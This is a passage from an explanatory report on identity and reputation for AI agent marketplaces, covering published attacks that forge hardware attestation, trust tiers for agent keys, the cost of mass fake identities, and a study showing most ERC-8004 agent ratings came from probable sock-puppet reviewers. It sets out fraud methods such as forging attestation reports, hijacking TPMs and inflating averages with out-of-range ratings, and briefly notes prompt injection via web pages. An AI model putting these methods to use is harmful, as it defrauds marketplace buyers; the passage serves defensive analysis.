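The attestation evidence covers the agent's prompt only if the designer included it, and even then a buyer would have to read the prompt or trust someone who had. An agent also reads web pages and messages that nobody measured in advance, and these may contain an attacker's instructions.

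In the May version, Drake calls a new agent with a security chip "an unknown quantity" and considers an agent with only a software key but years of good service more trustworthy.

### How researchers forged the evidence

Attestation reports can be false. Since September 2025, several research teams have broken the protection of enclaves and confidential virtual machines, which the industry calls trusted execution environments (TEEs). Some attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Others needed only control of the server's software.

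| Attack | What the attacker needed | What it exposed | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | A device costing under €50 and physical access | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers, including Intel attestation keys | Outside the products' scope |
| WireTap (September 2025) | Under $1,000 of equipment and less than 45 minutes with the server | An Intel attestation key | Outside the products' scope |
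| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 of equipment and about 15 minutes with the server | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Outside the products' scope |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Control of the server's software | Private keys in AMD virtual machines | AMD issued updates |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the server's firmware | Protected memory, and forged AMD reports | AMD issued updates |
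| DDRop (September 2026) | $159 in parts, brief physical access and control of the server's software | Protected memory, and forged Intel reports | Outside the products' scope |

Battering RAM follows an earlier attack in which the same team broke AMD's protection with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD issued software fixes for the earlier attack, but KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says Battering RAM shows that the weakness lies in the hardware design.

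WireTap describes using a leaked attestation key to forge a report, join a blockchain project's test network and receive a secret meant only for protected machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, quotes WireTap's advice that networks should require further permission instead of admitting anyone who has a valid attestation.

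*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that work on newer servers and undermine attestation evidence about AI models. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and used them to sign reports for programs that had no protection. They also presented a report from a graphics processor in another computer as if it came from their own. Their equipment was within a hobbyist's budget, although earlier work had estimated the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

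A leaked attestation key is worse for a reputation system than one stolen agent key, because an attacker can use it to forge attestations for any number of machines that don't exist. Intel's attestation reports normally include an identifier for the processor, so a reputation system could detect 400 reviewers that all appeared to use the same processor. But honest agents hosted on one large server would look similar.

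In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestation reports without extracting a key. They ran a virtual machine with software they chose, but Intel's processor signed a report describing a trusted program. The signature was genuine, so a list of leaked keys would not catch the forgery.

### What the makers said

Intel responded to the Battering RAM and WireTap attacks by saying it had never promised that its memory encryption would fully protect against someone with physical access to the server. Intel's later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), kept that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix either. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies gave the same answer to DDRop.

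Intel recommended a stronger mode of memory encryption on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode blocks some uses of DDRop but not the forged reports. A software update cannot fix this because the weakness is in how the processor encrypts memory.

The makers' position makes some sense for a bank that rents servers in a guarded building, where a stranger would struggle to install an interposer. It suits agent markets less well. The seller in Rotterdam has a reason to forge the evidence about its own agent, and because it owns the server that produces that evidence, it can work on the machine undisturbed for as long as it likes.

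Guarding the building would not have stopped the software attacks. StackWarp let someone in control of an AMD server run their own code inside a protected virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that in one test, researchers recovered a private key from a single faulty signature. Fabricked could make a malicious program pass as a trusted one and worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD could at least repair these flaws, so a cautious buyer can accept attestation reports only from updated machines.

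None of the six attacks targeted TPMs or security tokens, but these have had flaws too. In 2017 researchers discovered that many Infineon chips, including TPMs and the chips in Estonian identity cards, generated weak keys. An attacker with enough computing power could work out the private key from the public one.

Drake's October version lets the governance authority respond to such an event by declaring a maker's evidence unreliable. Agents that depend on that evidence can no longer claim hardware backing until they qualify again, but they keep their identifiers and records. An agent that also enrolled a device from another maker can switch to that device.

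### Who has the machine?

A genuine attestation report does not show whose building the machine is in. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines. Anyone with the right Intel processor could run that firmware in a basement, and the report would look just like one from Google's data centre.

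Intel has proposed a signed statement in which a company confirms that it controls a particular processor. According to the overview, the tools for this were not yet available. The Proof of Cloud project sends human witnesses to confirm where specific machines are, which is hard to do for large numbers of processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the evidence show that a machine belongs to an organisation whose premises are secure enough to prevent physical attacks.

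With any of these, the buyer has to trust an organisation as well as a chip, much as it trusts an issuer. A seller could get such an endorsement by moving its agent to a well-known cloud company, but a seller with a server in its own office may have nobody to vouch for it. Some blockchain networks already treat these cases differently. One lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join without individual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where they are, while machines elsewhere need a vote or a place on an approved list.

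### Why a rented or hijacked computer passes

An attacker can misuse a genuine chip without breaking it. A TPM signs for any software on its computer that has permission to use the key, so malware with that permission can produce valid signatures as the seller's agent.

The hardware still limits the damage malware can do. Malware that finds a key in an ordinary file can send a copy to the attacker, who can use it from anywhere, even after the owner has cleaned the computer. With a TPM, the attacker can sign only while the malware can reach the chip. But Drake's registry requires a signature to add another device, and the attacker could use that time to sign for a chip of their own and keep control of the identity. The owner can prevent this by turning on the registrar's lock.

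Hijacked computers could also supply new identities. An attacker who controls 400 home computers whose TPMs have never backed an agent could enrol each one and obtain 400 reviewers. Each reviewer would have a genuine certificate and a separate fingerprint, and would answer the registrar's challenge correctly. A victim who later tried to enrol an agent with the same computer would find its chip already registered to another agent.

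A fraudster could also get the same result with the owners' consent, by paying people a small fee to run a program that enrols their computer's TPM and answers later challenges. Many cloud machines wouldn't work for this because they offer virtual TPMs, which the cloud company creates in software and a registrar should recognise. The questions of how much a supply of physical chips costs and which buyers should insist on them belong in a discussion of trust tiers.

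The agent does not have to run on the computer whose chip it uses. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a relay attack on confidential computing, in which a compromised machine forwards a request for evidence to a clean machine and passes off the reply as its own. A fraudster's server could forward a TPM challenge to a rented home computer in the same way. The random number in the challenge does not stop this, because it only prevents the reuse of old answers and the home computer produces a new one. Drake's system can test whether an agent controls two devices at once, but he states that this test does not show how far apart they are.

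A related weakness affects buyers who connect to an honest service. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could redirect a connection after the client had asked for attestation, so that the client checked a genuine protected server but sent its data to a compromised one. The team tried seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this kind of attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The flaw affected Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

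Other researchers are more hopeful about a technical fix. *TEE Anchor* distinguishes weak designs, which bind only a random number into the report, from stronger ones that include details of the connection, such as the server's certificate. It also says that requesting the evidence after the encrypted connection is in place should prevent relays. Such a fix would help the importer's agent confirm that it is talking to the machine in the report, but would not reveal that the seller had rented the machine for the afternoon.

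## Trust tiers, from hardware-backed to software-only identity

The registrar checks the evidence about a seller's chip and puts a trust tier, a label for how strongly the seller's identifier is backed, in the seller's credential. A buyer's agent normally sees none of that evidence.

### The five tiers

Drake's October version defines five tiers, from "sovereign" at the top to "declared" at the bottom.

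| Tier | What backs the identifier | How hard it is to multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Physical chip ("sovereign") | A TPM, either a separate chip or a function of the main processor | Each identity needs another chip |
| Portable token ("portable") | A security token or smart card | Each identity needs another token |
| Enclave ("enclave") | A key in a protected area of a device | The device's owner can often create more keys |
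| Virtual chip ("virtual") | A simulated TPM or a key held by a cloud service | Whoever runs the infrastructure can create more |
| Software key ("declared") | A key stored as ordinary data | Anyone can create thousands in a second |

Only the top two tiers limit the number of identities by the number of physical objects. Drake rated the enclave and virtual tiers "medium" for resistance to Sybil attacks in the May version, but did not claim physical scarcity for either in the October version.

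Hardware can protect a key without making identities scarce. Banks, for example, keep keys in hardware security modules, devices that resist theft very well, but one module can hold thousands of keys. A buyer worried about a thief copying a seller's key could reasonably accept a key stored in such a module. But a marketplace should not rely on these keys to establish that 400 reviewers are 400 separate parties, because one operator could have created all 400 keys in an afternoon.

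The enclave tier may not protect the key, because a software key can pass the trust-on-first-use check. Drake therefore forbids relying parties from treating the enclave label alone as proof that nobody can extract the key.

### What 10,000 identities cost

The table gives estimates of what a fraudster would pay for 10,000 identities at each tier. The prices are round figures and vary with the supplier and order size.

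| Tier | What the fraudster needs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Physical chip | 10,000 TPM chips at $3 each in bulk, or 10,000 cheap computers at $150 each | $30,000 to $1.5 million |
| Portable token | 10,000 tokens at $55 each | $550,000 |
| Enclave | One computer that can create 10,000 protected keys | $600 |
| Virtual chip | 10,000 small cloud machines for an hour each, at one cent an hour | $100 |
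| Software key | 500 hours on small cloud machines, at one cent an hour | $5 |

The software figure depends on how fast registrars allow agents to enrol. In the May version, Drake suggested a starting limit of 20 software enrolments per internet address per hour. At that rate, 10,000 enrolments from one address take 500 hours, or about three weeks. A fraudster with 100 addresses needs only five hours, or half an hour if ten registrars each apply the limit separately.

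Counting addresses is also less useful under IPv6, the newer addressing system, because a single rented server often comes with a block of 18 billion billion addresses. A registrar would have to apply the limit to the whole block. The October version drops the figure of 20. Under that version, registrars should limit the volume of enrolments at every tier, and the registry operator must enforce its own limits.

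The range for physical chips is wide because it is unclear what a fraudster has to buy. The enrolment procedure in the October version exchanges messages only with the TPM, so a registrar cannot tell from it whether the chip sits in a server or on a cheap test board. If registrars accept loose chips, top-tier identities could cost much less than those backed by tokens, even though Drake gives the top tier the strongest claim to scarcity.

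Using the chips takes work too. An agent must sign a fresh challenge whenever it needs a new credential, so each fake reviewer's chip has to be connected when that reviewer posts. Swapping 10,000 chips by hand, at a minute each, would take one person about four working weeks. Connecting many chips at once would save labour but require more equipment.

For the 400 fake reviewers in the earlier examples, tokens would cost about $22,000 and loose chips about $1,200. Separate domain names would cost about $4,000 a year, and World credentials about $12,000 at their 2023 black-market price. Software keys would cost about 20 cents.

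### Why the price can mislead

A fraudster may need only a few identities. Ten tokens cost $550, and ten agents that trade only with one another can build impressive records. If each agent buys 45 five-cent queries from each of the other nine, every agent ends up with 405 ratings. The payments stay within the group, so the fraudster loses only the transaction fees. A reputation system can reduce this problem by counting reviewers instead of ratings, which would give each agent a count of nine. But nine good reviews may be enough in a market where most sellers are new.

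The price of a device also matters less when there is more to steal. In the earlier example of an agent that could cheat and start again, a new identity cost 5, and cheating was profitable only if it gained the agent more than 185. If those amounts are in dollars, requiring a $55 token raises the threshold to $235, so an agent holding $300 in prepayments would still gain by cheating. Most of the deterrent comes from the $180 of income the agent would lose while rebuilding its record.

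Permanent registration does make repeated cheating more expensive. An operator that resets its identity every month would need a new token each time, which would cost $660 a year. It could recover some of that by selling the used tokens to people who want them for other purposes.

A fraudster who controls hijacked computers doesn't need to buy chips, because the computers already contain them. In 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up 911 S5, a network of hijacked home computers that it linked to more than 19 million internet addresses. One computer can have many addresses over time, and many of the computers may have been too old to have a suitable TPM, but 10,000 usable ones would still be a small fraction of such a network. The network would also defeat a limit on enrolments per address, since each computer has its own internet connection.

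A cost per identity is most useful against someone who needs many identities, has to pay for each and can gain little from any one of them.

### Why a good score does not repair a weak tier

A trust tier doesn't show whether an agent does good work. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), the AGTP-TRUST draft mentioned earlier, therefore gives each agent both a tier and a separate score for its behaviour.

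The tiers in AGTP-TRUST depend on how the issuer verified the agent's registration, and they do not require a security chip:

- At Tier 1, the issuer has checked that the operator controls a domain name, recorded the registration in a public log, or checked both a domain name and a blockchain address.
- At Tier 2, an organisation says that the agent belongs to it, but nobody has verified this. The agent carries a warning, and without a further certificate it may do little more than read information.
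- Tier 3 is for testing only.

A Tier 1 agent can therefore have a software key. The operator may not need a domain, because a valid certificate and an entry in a public log are enough. The log shows that nobody has secretly changed the registration since it was logged, but not how many other agents the same operator has registered. A buyer cannot treat "Tier 1" in this system as equivalent to the top tier in Drake's.

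The behaviour score runs from 0 to 1, and new agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60. In Hood's examples, a Tier 1 agent with a well-verified identity but a poor record scores 0.30, and a Tier 2 agent with a strong record scores 0.85.

The buyer should not choose the agent with 0.85 on its score alone. The score summarises the evidence under an identifier, while the tier affects how easily someone could have faked that evidence. An agent with a weak tier may have invented its customers or had its key stolen, or it may be able to abandon its record and lose almost nothing. More good ratings do not solve any of these problems.

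Hood compares the scores to credit ratings and invites credit bureaus such as Experian to produce them. A credit bureau can rely on government-issued identifiers, and most people cannot get a thousand of those. A bureau that scored Tier 2 agents would lack that protection against one person holding many identities.

A software-only agent's ratings are still good evidence if they come from, say, 400 established companies that each paid it for real work, because those reviewers are not fake identities. The reviewers' tier can therefore matter more than the agent's own. A software-only agent with 40 reviewers that each have a token may deserve more confidence than an agent with a security chip and 400 reviewers that have only software keys.

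Combining both kinds of evidence into one number can hide a weak identity. An agent that scores 0.20 for identity verification and 0.95 on each of three other measures averages about 0.76. Hood therefore recommends against simple averages and advises issuers to let a low identity or attestation score dominate the total. Taking the lowest score, for example, would give this agent 0.20.

That advice is hard to reconcile with the Tier 2 agent that scores 0.85, since nobody has verified the agent's identity. An issuer that followed the advice would probably give it a much lower total. A buyer therefore needs to know whether an issuer has already lowered an agent's score for its tier. Otherwise the buyer may penalise the agent twice or not at all. Issuers do not have to publish their formulas, though Hood recommends it.

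AGTP-TRUST lets the seller's own server state the agent's tier in a header on each response. The header must match the tier the operator wrote in the agent's identity document, but the issuer signs the document and not the header, so a careful buyer checks the document and the evidence behind it.

### A server with a thousand agents

The rule of one identity per device also restricts honest operators. If a logistics company runs a thousand agents on one server, each with its own instructions and customers, the server's TPM can back an identity for only one of them. The company could buy 999 tokens for about $55,000, but connecting them would be difficult because a USB controller supports at most 127 devices.

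The company could instead put all its agents under one identity. Drake accepts this for copies of the same agent, since he wants an identity for each actor that others can hold separately accountable, not for every running program. But if the agents do different work, their ratings become mixed, as in the earlier shared-wallet example.

A single TPM may also be too slow. If it takes a tenth of a second to sign a message, a thousand agents sharing it can sign only ten messages a second in total. The May version let an agent use its chip to authorise a faster software key for up to an hour, although someone could copy that key. The October version requires the chip's own key. It recommends signing once to open an encrypted connection and then sending many requests over it, which works well for regular customers but less well for customers who each buy only one query.

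Another option is to give each agent a virtual or software identity and have the company vouch for all of them with its own hardware-backed identity. Customers could then rate agents separately, and a reputation system could still link them to the same operator. But this requires the company to be honest about which agents it runs, and it has little reason to admit that it runs a reviewer that praises its other agents.

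### Agents in the cloud

Many agents run as cloud functions, small programs that a cloud company starts on demand on whichever machine is free. The function has no chip of its own, because the physical TPM belongs to the company's server, which may run programs for hundreds of customers in a day. In the May version, Drake cites cloud functions as one reason to let agents without hardware join.

Such an agent can use a key held by a cloud service and join the virtual tier. The cloud company may protect that key better than a small operator could protect a token, but an agent with a token still ranks higher. That ranking makes sense for counting reviewers, but much less as a measure of how safely a seller keeps its key.

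The operator could also plug a token into an office computer and have the cloud function contact it for each signature. An honest operator could qualify for the portable tier this way, but a fraudster could do the same with a rented home computer. The agent would depend on the office's internet connection, and a buyer could not tell from its tier where it runs.

### When the only device is lost

An agent with a software key can survive the loss of its computer if the operator has kept a copy of the key. A hardware-backed agent can do so only if the operator has already enrolled a second device. Once that second device approves a replacement, the registry permanently disables the lost one.

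Suppose 2% of devices fail each year. An agent with a single device then has about a 10% chance of losing its identity within five years. If it has two devices and the operator replaces a failed one within a week, the chance falls to about one in 13,000, assuming the failures are independent. A fire that destroyed both devices would still end the identity, which is a reason to keep the backup in another building.

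The backup costs another $55, and the token used for it can never back an identity of its own. It also gives a thief a second target. Whoever can sign with the backup can disable the main device, unless the operator has turned on the registrar's lock.

An operator can permanently restrict an agent to one device, but the agent's identity then can't be recovered if the device fails. In the October version, Drake suggests that an authority for surgical robots might certify only agents with this restriction, so that nobody could move an approved identity to other hardware. In the May version, Drake advised against the restriction for medical robots and other high-value systems, because a single hardware failure would be catastrophic. A hospital more worried about substitution than failure might prefer the restriction, but it would need a plan for replacing the robot's identity along with its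 hardware.

### Permanent links between devices and agents

The registry never releases a chip, so one mistake, such as enrolling a computer for a brief experiment, permanently prevents that computer's chip from backing any other agent.

The registry's record of these links could also expose people if it leaked. A token's fingerprint is a hash of its serial number, which has only eight digits in the draft's example, and an ordinary computer could hash every eight-digit number in less than a minute. Anyone who obtained the fingerprints could work out the serial numbers, and a company's equipment list might show which employee had each token. TPM fingerprints are harder to reverse because they are hashes of long public keys. The October version requires the registry operator to encrypt all fingerprints.

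Buyers can still link everything an agent does under the same identifier, which makes ratings useful. In the May version, Drake argues that the reasons for letting people use pseudonyms, such as political speech, do not apply to machines. This overlooks that agents act for people. An agent that buys medical advice or researches a career change reveals something about its user, whatever rights the agent has. The October version acknowledges that an agent's identifier can indirectly expose information about its operator, customers or users.

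### Taking a record from software to hardware

A small operator might start with a free software key and buy a hardware token once its agent has regular customers. The May version did not make clear whether the agent could keep its record after the upgrade. Drake mentioned agents upgrading to hardware tiers, but also prohibited software keys on any identity with a hardware device. The agent needed its software key to authorise the new device but could not have both, and Drake did not explain how to replace one with the other.

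The October version solves this by replacing the key in a single step:

1. The registry creates a new challenge that names the agent, both keys and the requested change.
2. The old software key and the new hardware key both sign that challenge.
3. The registrar checks the new device, and the registry confirms that it has never backed another identity.
4. The registry adds the new key and permanently disables the old one.

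An agent that moves from a software key to a hardware key keeps its identifier and its ratings. It cannot keep the software key as a backup, because anyone with a copy could take over an identity that buyers believed to be hardware-backed. The operator should therefore enrol a second hardware device soon after the move. An identity can never move back down a tier, so an operator that later moves its agent to a cloud function must arrange remote access to a hardware token or give up the agent's ratings.

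The upgrade protects the agent's key from then on, but it does not make the old ratings more reliable. For about $5, a fraudster could create 10,000 software identities, have them rate one another highly, and then buy a single token for the one with the best record. That identity's credential would show the portable tier beside hundreds of ratings from identities that cost almost nothing.

A reputation service can guard against this by saving the tiers of both the agent and the reviewer with each feedback record. The tiers are available at that point because an agent's credential includes the tier of the key it is using. They are much harder to recover later. The registry may show when an agent last changed its keys, but the next change overwrites that date, and public lookups do not show the agent's earlier keys.

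A thief who has copied an agent's software key can also use the upgrade to authorise their own token, and the registry will then permanently disable the owner's key. This gives the thief sole control of the agent and its record, whereas without the upgrade the owner could still sign as the agent too. The registrar's lock can prevent this, so it is worth turning on before an agent's record becomes valuable.

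Drake's trial registry cannot yet carry out upgrades. AGTP-TRUST has no procedure for them, and Hood lists this as an open item, along with what should happen when a Tier 1 agent's operator loses the domain name that qualified the agent for that tier.

### Turning tiers into limits

Each relying party decides how to treat each tier. In the May version, Drake suggests that a financial service might accept only physical chips and tokens, while a public chat service might accept every tier but allow some agents to send more messages than others. MailPal, an email service for AI agents that Drake also runs, already sets different sending limits for different tiers.

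One way to choose a limit is to keep what a new identity can gain below what it costs. Suppose a marketplace for port data lets buyers prepay sellers, and wants to limit how much a new seller could take before disappearing. Using the prices above, it might adopt this policy:

| Tier of the new seller | Cost of another identity | Prepayments it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Portable token | $55 | $40 |
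| Physical chip | $3 | $2 |
| Enclave, virtual chip or software key | 6 cents or less | None; buyers pay for each query |

A fraudster who buys a token to steal $40 loses $15. The policy sets a higher limit for tokens than for chips, on the assumption that fraudsters can enrol loose chips. If registrars found a way to exclude loose chips, the limit for chips could rise. The marketplace should apply the limit to the agent's identifier, so that a seller with both a chip and a token does not get two allowances.

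Per-seller limits don't work for software keys, however low they are. An identity costs about a twentieth of a cent, so even a single five-cent sale of invented data returns a hundred times the cost. With 10,000 identities, a fraudster could spend $5 and collect $500. The marketplace would need a combined limit, such as $20 a day across all new sellers in the lower tiers. That would cap the fraudster's take, but the 10,000 fake sellers might use up the whole allowance and leave honest newcomers with no sales.

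Hijacked computers undermine the policy as well, because a fraudster who pays nothing for the chips in them can profit from a $2 limit. The marketplace could also impose a combined limit on new sellers with chips, or require a deposit from any seller that wants to hold more money.

Once a seller has a record, the marketplace can raise its limit, but it must also decide how recent the seller's score must be. Hood recommends accepting a score up to 24 hours old for reading information, but no more than 30 seconds old for a purchase. The draft also says that issuers should refresh the scores of agents involved in transactions at least every five minutes. An issuer that refreshed a score only every five minutes would have one recent enough for a purchase just a tenth of the time. Buyers may set looser age limits, and a day-old score would probably be enough for a five-cent query.

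## How ERC-8004 records ratings, and how easily they were faked

A marketplace that raises a seller's limits as the seller's record grows depends on the ratings in that record. ERC-8004, the proposed standard for listing and rating agents, keeps those ratings on public blockchains, where anyone can read them and trace the wallets that wrote them. Researchers did this for every rating on three blockchains and found little evidence that the ratings came from real customers.

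### The three registries

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and within days on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. It defines three registries. Each is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain under rules everyone can see.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which lists the agent's name, description and services. The number is an NFT, so the owner can sell it along with the agent's ratings. A sale clears the agent's payment address, and the new owner must prove control of a wallet before listing it as the new address. The registry does not check a file's claims about the agent's registrations on other blockchains. Registering costs little more than a transaction fee, so an operator can abandon a bad record and start again almost as cheaply as in Friedman and Resnick's market, where names are free.

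The Reputation Registry stores feedback records. The Validation Registry lets an agent ask an independent validator to check a job, for example by running it again, and the validator answers with a number from 0 to 100.

### What a rating contains

The company QuickNode runs a website for browsing the registries. The table breaks down a rating from Base, dated 2 June, that appears on the site (QuickNode, 2026).

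| Part of the record | What it holds | In this rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The number of the rated agent | 54310 |
| Reviewer | The wallet that sent the rating | An address beginning 0x6564 |
| Value | A number, and how many of its digits are decimals | 95, no decimals |
| Tags | Up to two labels of the reviewer's choice | "successRate" and "sybil-detector" |
| Attached file (optional) | A longer report, perhaps with a proof of payment | A description of what the reviewer checked |

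The reviewer labelled the 95 as a success rate, but the attached file describes looking at the agent's listing and checking that it responded, and doesn't mention a paid job. Another reviewer gave an agent on Ethereum a score of 80 the day after the launch. The reviewer's whole explanation, shown in QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), is that standardised agent interactions will "change the industry".

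Any wallet can rate any agent, except those of the agent's owner and approved operators. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) compares the registry with an ordinary review site, whose owner can invent good reviews and delete bad ones. The registry takes the reviewer's address from the transaction, so nobody can write a rating in another wallet's name without its key. Reviewers can revoke their own ratings, but a revoked rating stays visible, and anyone can reply to a rating. Readers can see which wallet wrote each rating, but not whether the wallet's owner was ever a customer.

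The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required every reviewer to register as an agent, and required the seller to authorise a customer's feedback when accepting the job. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, let unregistered customers write reviews but kept the seller's authorisation. The version that went live requires neither registration nor the seller's authorisation.

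The authorisation rule did little to prevent fake praise, because a dishonest seller could authorise its own fake customers. A seller could also refuse to authorise customers who seemed likely to complain. But the rule did stop strangers from posting false bad ratings about a seller, and the live version has no replacement for it.

### The reader chooses the reviewers

A buyer's agent sends the registry the seller's number, a list of reviewers and, optionally, a tag. The registry returns the average of the matching ratings, but doesn't store an overall score.

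Suppose the port data seller has ten ratings averaging 80 from shipping companies and ten ratings of 100 from wallets that its own operator created. The registry correctly averages the ratings from whichever reviewers a buyer lists. A buyer who lists all twenty gets 90, one who lists only the shipping companies gets 80, and one who unknowingly lists only the operator's wallets gets 100.

Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, which documents software for using the registry, warns that the list of reviewers must not be empty, because averaging everyone's ratings invites Sybil attacks. However, the registry also supplies the addresses of everyone who has rated an agent, so a careless buyer can submit the full list and get the average that the rule was meant to prevent.

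### 173,000 registrations

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, the fees people paid and payments made through x402.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
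| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid registration file that declared at least one service, and those services may not all work. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. Owners who added a missing file later nearly always did so within a day, so most of these agents will probably never have one.

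Many of the agents that did have files were copies. The same description, of a trading agent that works on several blockchains, appeared for 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 0.9% of agents had both a fairly complete file and an owner who had done something with the agent after setting it up.

On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the agents. Some platforms register agents for their users, so the agents in one wallet are not always run by one operator. An account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

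Xiong and colleagues then set four conditions that a score must meet before a buyer can rely on it:

- The ratings behind it all use the same scale.
- A few dishonest ratings cannot move it far.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction.
- Manipulating it costs more than the manipulation can gain.

The ratings under ERC-8004 met none of them.

### Ratings on different scales

The standard lets reviewers record almost any number. The examples in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* include an 89% success rate, 99.77% uptime, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560. Averaging those four numbers gives about 327, a meaningless score that would rise if the agent became slower.

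On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those recorded revenue. Another 20 were negative.

A buyer can filter ratings by tag, but reviewers use the same tag differently. Half of the 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum were between 4 and 86, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. The tag "reachable" is supposed to be 1 for yes and 0 for no, yet one reviewer entered 65. All 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" on Base were zero.

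QuickNode's website handles part of the problem by counting only values from 0 to 100 under tags that look like scores. But if "review" is one of those tags, the site will treat a rating of 4 out of 5 as 4 out of 100.

Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both the BSC and Base blockchains, and the agents' scores on one showed no correlation with their scores on the other. If the scores measured quality, an agent should do about equally well on both. Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which leaves little variation to compare, but on Base the same agents ranged from 40 to 100.

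### How many fake ratings it takes

The registry calculates a plain average. If every rating is at most 100, the number of fake ratings needed to raise an agent's score is:

*fake ratings = existing ratings × (target − current average) ÷ (100 − target)*

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 could raise its average to 90 with ten fake ratings of 100. The median fee for a rating on Base was $0.0027, so this would cost less than three cents. Reaching 95 would take 30 fake ratings and cost about eight cents. An agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 80 could reach 90 for $2.70.

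Many honest ratings make this kind of manipulation more expensive, but most agents have few. Rated agents on Ethereum averaged two ratings each. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed only one top rating to reach 90.

A cheat can submit ratings above 100, because the registry accepts values up to 10³⁸. For the agent with ten ratings, a single rating of 190 would also raise the average from 80 to 90, since (10 × 80 + 190) ÷ 11 = 90.

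The same trick can lower a rival's average. The agent with the most ratings in the study had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Buyers can ignore ratings outside the expected range, but this doesn't exclude a false rating of 0 or 100.

### Reviews without customers

A reviewer may attach a proof of payment or a reference to a particular task. Reviewers claimed to have a proof of payment for 772 of the 155,300 ratings and referred to a task in another 81, so more than 99% had neither.

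Real customers who did not bother to attach evidence probably don't account for all the ratings that lack it. Xiong and colleagues tested this explanation on Base by checking whether each reviewer's wallet had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses, to anyone. Only 6.2% of reviewers had made one, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may be real customers who paid from another wallet or used a free service, but it is hard to believe that this explains all 94% of them.

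The registry does not check the evidence that reviewers attach. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed proof of payment came from reviewers that the study flagged as probable fakes, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

A proper check would confirm that the reviewer paid the agent before rating it. Xiong and colleagues could not run this check reliably, because several agents may share one payment address. Other payments go through escrow, an account that holds the buyer's money until the job is finished. The payment into escrow doesn't show which agent will receive it, and the escrow service pays the seller at a different address from the one in the registry.

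### What manipulation costs and what it gains

To estimate what a score might be worth, Xiong and colleagues added up the x402 payments they could trace to individual agents on Base. Among agents with any such payments, the median total was 70 cents, about 259 times the fee for one rating, and the mean was $16.74.

These figures are only a rough guide. They leave out payments through escrow and to shared addresses, so many agents will have earned more. They also measure an agent's past sales, while a cheat's gain from one fake rating is the extra business that the better score brings. This hardly matters because the fee is so low that one extra five-cent sale of invented port data would pay for 18 fake ratings.

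The 400 fake ratings in the earlier examples would cost about $1.08 in fees on Base and $22 on Ethereum. Using a different wallet for each rating would add the cost of funding 400 wallets. Separate wallets may not be necessary, since the registry lets one wallet rate the same agent repeatedly. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

### Tracing reviewers by their first deposit

A new wallet cannot normally pay a transaction fee until someone sends it some of the blockchain's own currency. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for reviewers with a common source:

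1. They found the wallet that had first funded each reviewer.
2. They followed those deposits back to earlier funders, and put reviewers with the same original funder in one group.
3. They joined groups on different blockchains if the same wallet had funded both.

If the operator of the port data agent created 400 reviewers and funded them all from one wallet, this method would put them in a single group.

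| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect on the scores of agents that also had other ratings | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

Without the flagged reviewers, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents would have no ratings left. (The paper's opening summary gives slightly different shares of such agents, of 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%.)

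### Does a shared funder prove coordination?

A common funder is a reason for suspicion but not proof. Exchanges often send cryptocurrency to thousands of customers from the same wallet, so two strangers who withdrew from one exchange and then reviewed an agent could end up in one group. An app that gives each new user a few cents for fees would create the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues excluded deposits from smart contracts but describe no such exclusion for exchanges.

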